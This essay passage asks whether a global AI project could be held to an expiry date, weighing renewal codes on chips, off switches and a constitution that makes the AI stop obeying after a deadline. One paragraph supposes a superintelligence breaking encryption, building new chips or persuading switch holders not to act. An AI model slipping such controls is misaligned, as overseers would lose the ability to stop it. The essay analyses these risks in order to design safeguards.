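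Colombia's constitutional court was the only court to stop an attempt to evade term limits, and courts contributed to about 30% of the successful attempts. Broad coalitions of parties, students, unions and clergy defeated most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned the parliament building. Popular resistance has been the most successful defence of term limits, but it may also be the defence that AI weakens most.

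Limits on a government's tasks can also fail. Somin argues in a Cato Institute essay that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, especially in crises, and that politicians often drop their federal principles when these become inconvenient. He is right about the general tendency but seems wrong about Canada. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) studied six federations over their whole histories and found that centralisation was the dominant trend, with Canada as an exception.

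Canada is an exception that shows centralisation isn't inevitable. Its provinces have their own legislatures and tax revenue, and Quebec has twice voted on whether to leave, which gives the federal government a reason to be careful. A singleton that allowed no secession would have less to fear from a discontented province.

Expanding central power isn't always an abuse. American voters wanted national pensions, and black Americans needed federal help against state governments that denied them the vote. A world authority might also take on new tasks because people asked it to. The danger is that people might be unable to take those tasks back.

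### Who can enforce an expiry date?

An expiry date limits a ruler only if someone can enforce it once it passes. In a democracy, soldiers and officials can start taking orders from the winner of the next election. Between countries, other states can threaten sanctions or war. But a project powerful enough to stop every rival from building superintelligence could probably also ignore its mandate. Forethought leaves open whether it is technically feasible to enforce commitments on a member that has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

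The founders might try to give the project enough power to stop any one country, but not all of them together. Suppose it had 40% of the world's military strength and no country had more than 15%. It could stop a single country from building a forbidden weapon, but the other countries together could remove it if it refused to leave. It would not be a singleton, but it might still be strong enough to prevent most disasters.

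This would require countries to agree on whether the project was breaking the rules or enforcing them, and to unite against it only when it was breaking them. After an intelligence explosion, a small lead in AI could also matter more than having 60% of the world's missiles.

Even a project that wanted to give up power on time would need a successor. When a Roman dictator resigned, the consuls were still in office. But if the project had shut down all rival AI development and then dissolved itself, the race it had prevented could resume immediately. Its members would therefore probably hand their monopoly to a permanent body instead of abolishing it. They could then easily justify staying by claiming that this body wasn't ready, and the claim might be true.

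A better rule would make the project's power lapse unless others renewed it. For example, its chips might run only with a code that two-thirds of the world's governments had to renew every month. Governments could then stop the project by refusing to renew the code, without having to overpower it. This would also give countries outside the founding group a real veto, though a hostile group of governments could use it to extort favours or shut down the AI during an emergency. The arrangement would work only while the project couldn't make chips that ran without the code.

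### Whether the safeguards would survive superintelligence

Physical safeguards look most useful before anyone has superintelligence. At that stage, copying the weights, replacing the chips and seizing foreign data centres would take time, and other countries could respond. A US president considering a takeover of the project might decide it wasn't worth the risk. Even a six-month delay could be very valuable if it let the other founders cut off chip supplies.

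The switches look much weaker against a superintelligence. A superintelligence helping one country might find a flaw in the encryption software, design factories for new chips, or persuade the people who held the switches not to use them. It could have years to do so, since the interim arrangement could last for five years after AGI. MacAskill considers a scenario in which the efficiency of AI algorithms improves 100,000-fold in a single year, so a switch that engineers had tested against the first AGI might not stop its successors.

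An off switch also becomes harder to use as people come to rely on the AI. In the first year, turning the AI off might delay some research. Five years later, if it ran hospitals, power stations and food deliveries, turning it off could kill millions of people. The founders would hesitate to do that over a missed deadline, and a government that planned to miss the deadline would know this.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If so, the safeguards might hold for longer, because no one would get so far ahead so quickly, but there would also be less need for a monopoly. A larger, faster explosion would strengthen the argument for the project but make the safeguards less reliable.

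The most promising answer may be to build the limits into the AI. MacAskill's draft already proposes that the AI's constitution should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. The constitution could also require the AI to stop obeying the project's board after the deadline, unless a specified group of governments had renewed the mandate. To remove this rule, someone would have to retrain the AI, and six founders would first have to agree to unlock the weights. Unlike a kill switch, the rule would not weaken as the AI became more capable, provided the AI's aims stayed the same.

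That depends on solving alignment and on writing a rule clear enough to apply in a crisis. If two groups each claimed to be the lawful successor, the AI would have to choose between them. The six founders could still agree to retrain it, so countries outside the group should hold some of the keys.

If this worked, no human government could stay in power past its term, because the AI would stop obeying it. The AI would then be very like Bostrom's minimal singleton. It would be hardly noticeable between deadlines, but no government could overrule it when one arrived. The AI's own mandate would have to be either permanent or limited by an expiry date that someone else would have to enforce.
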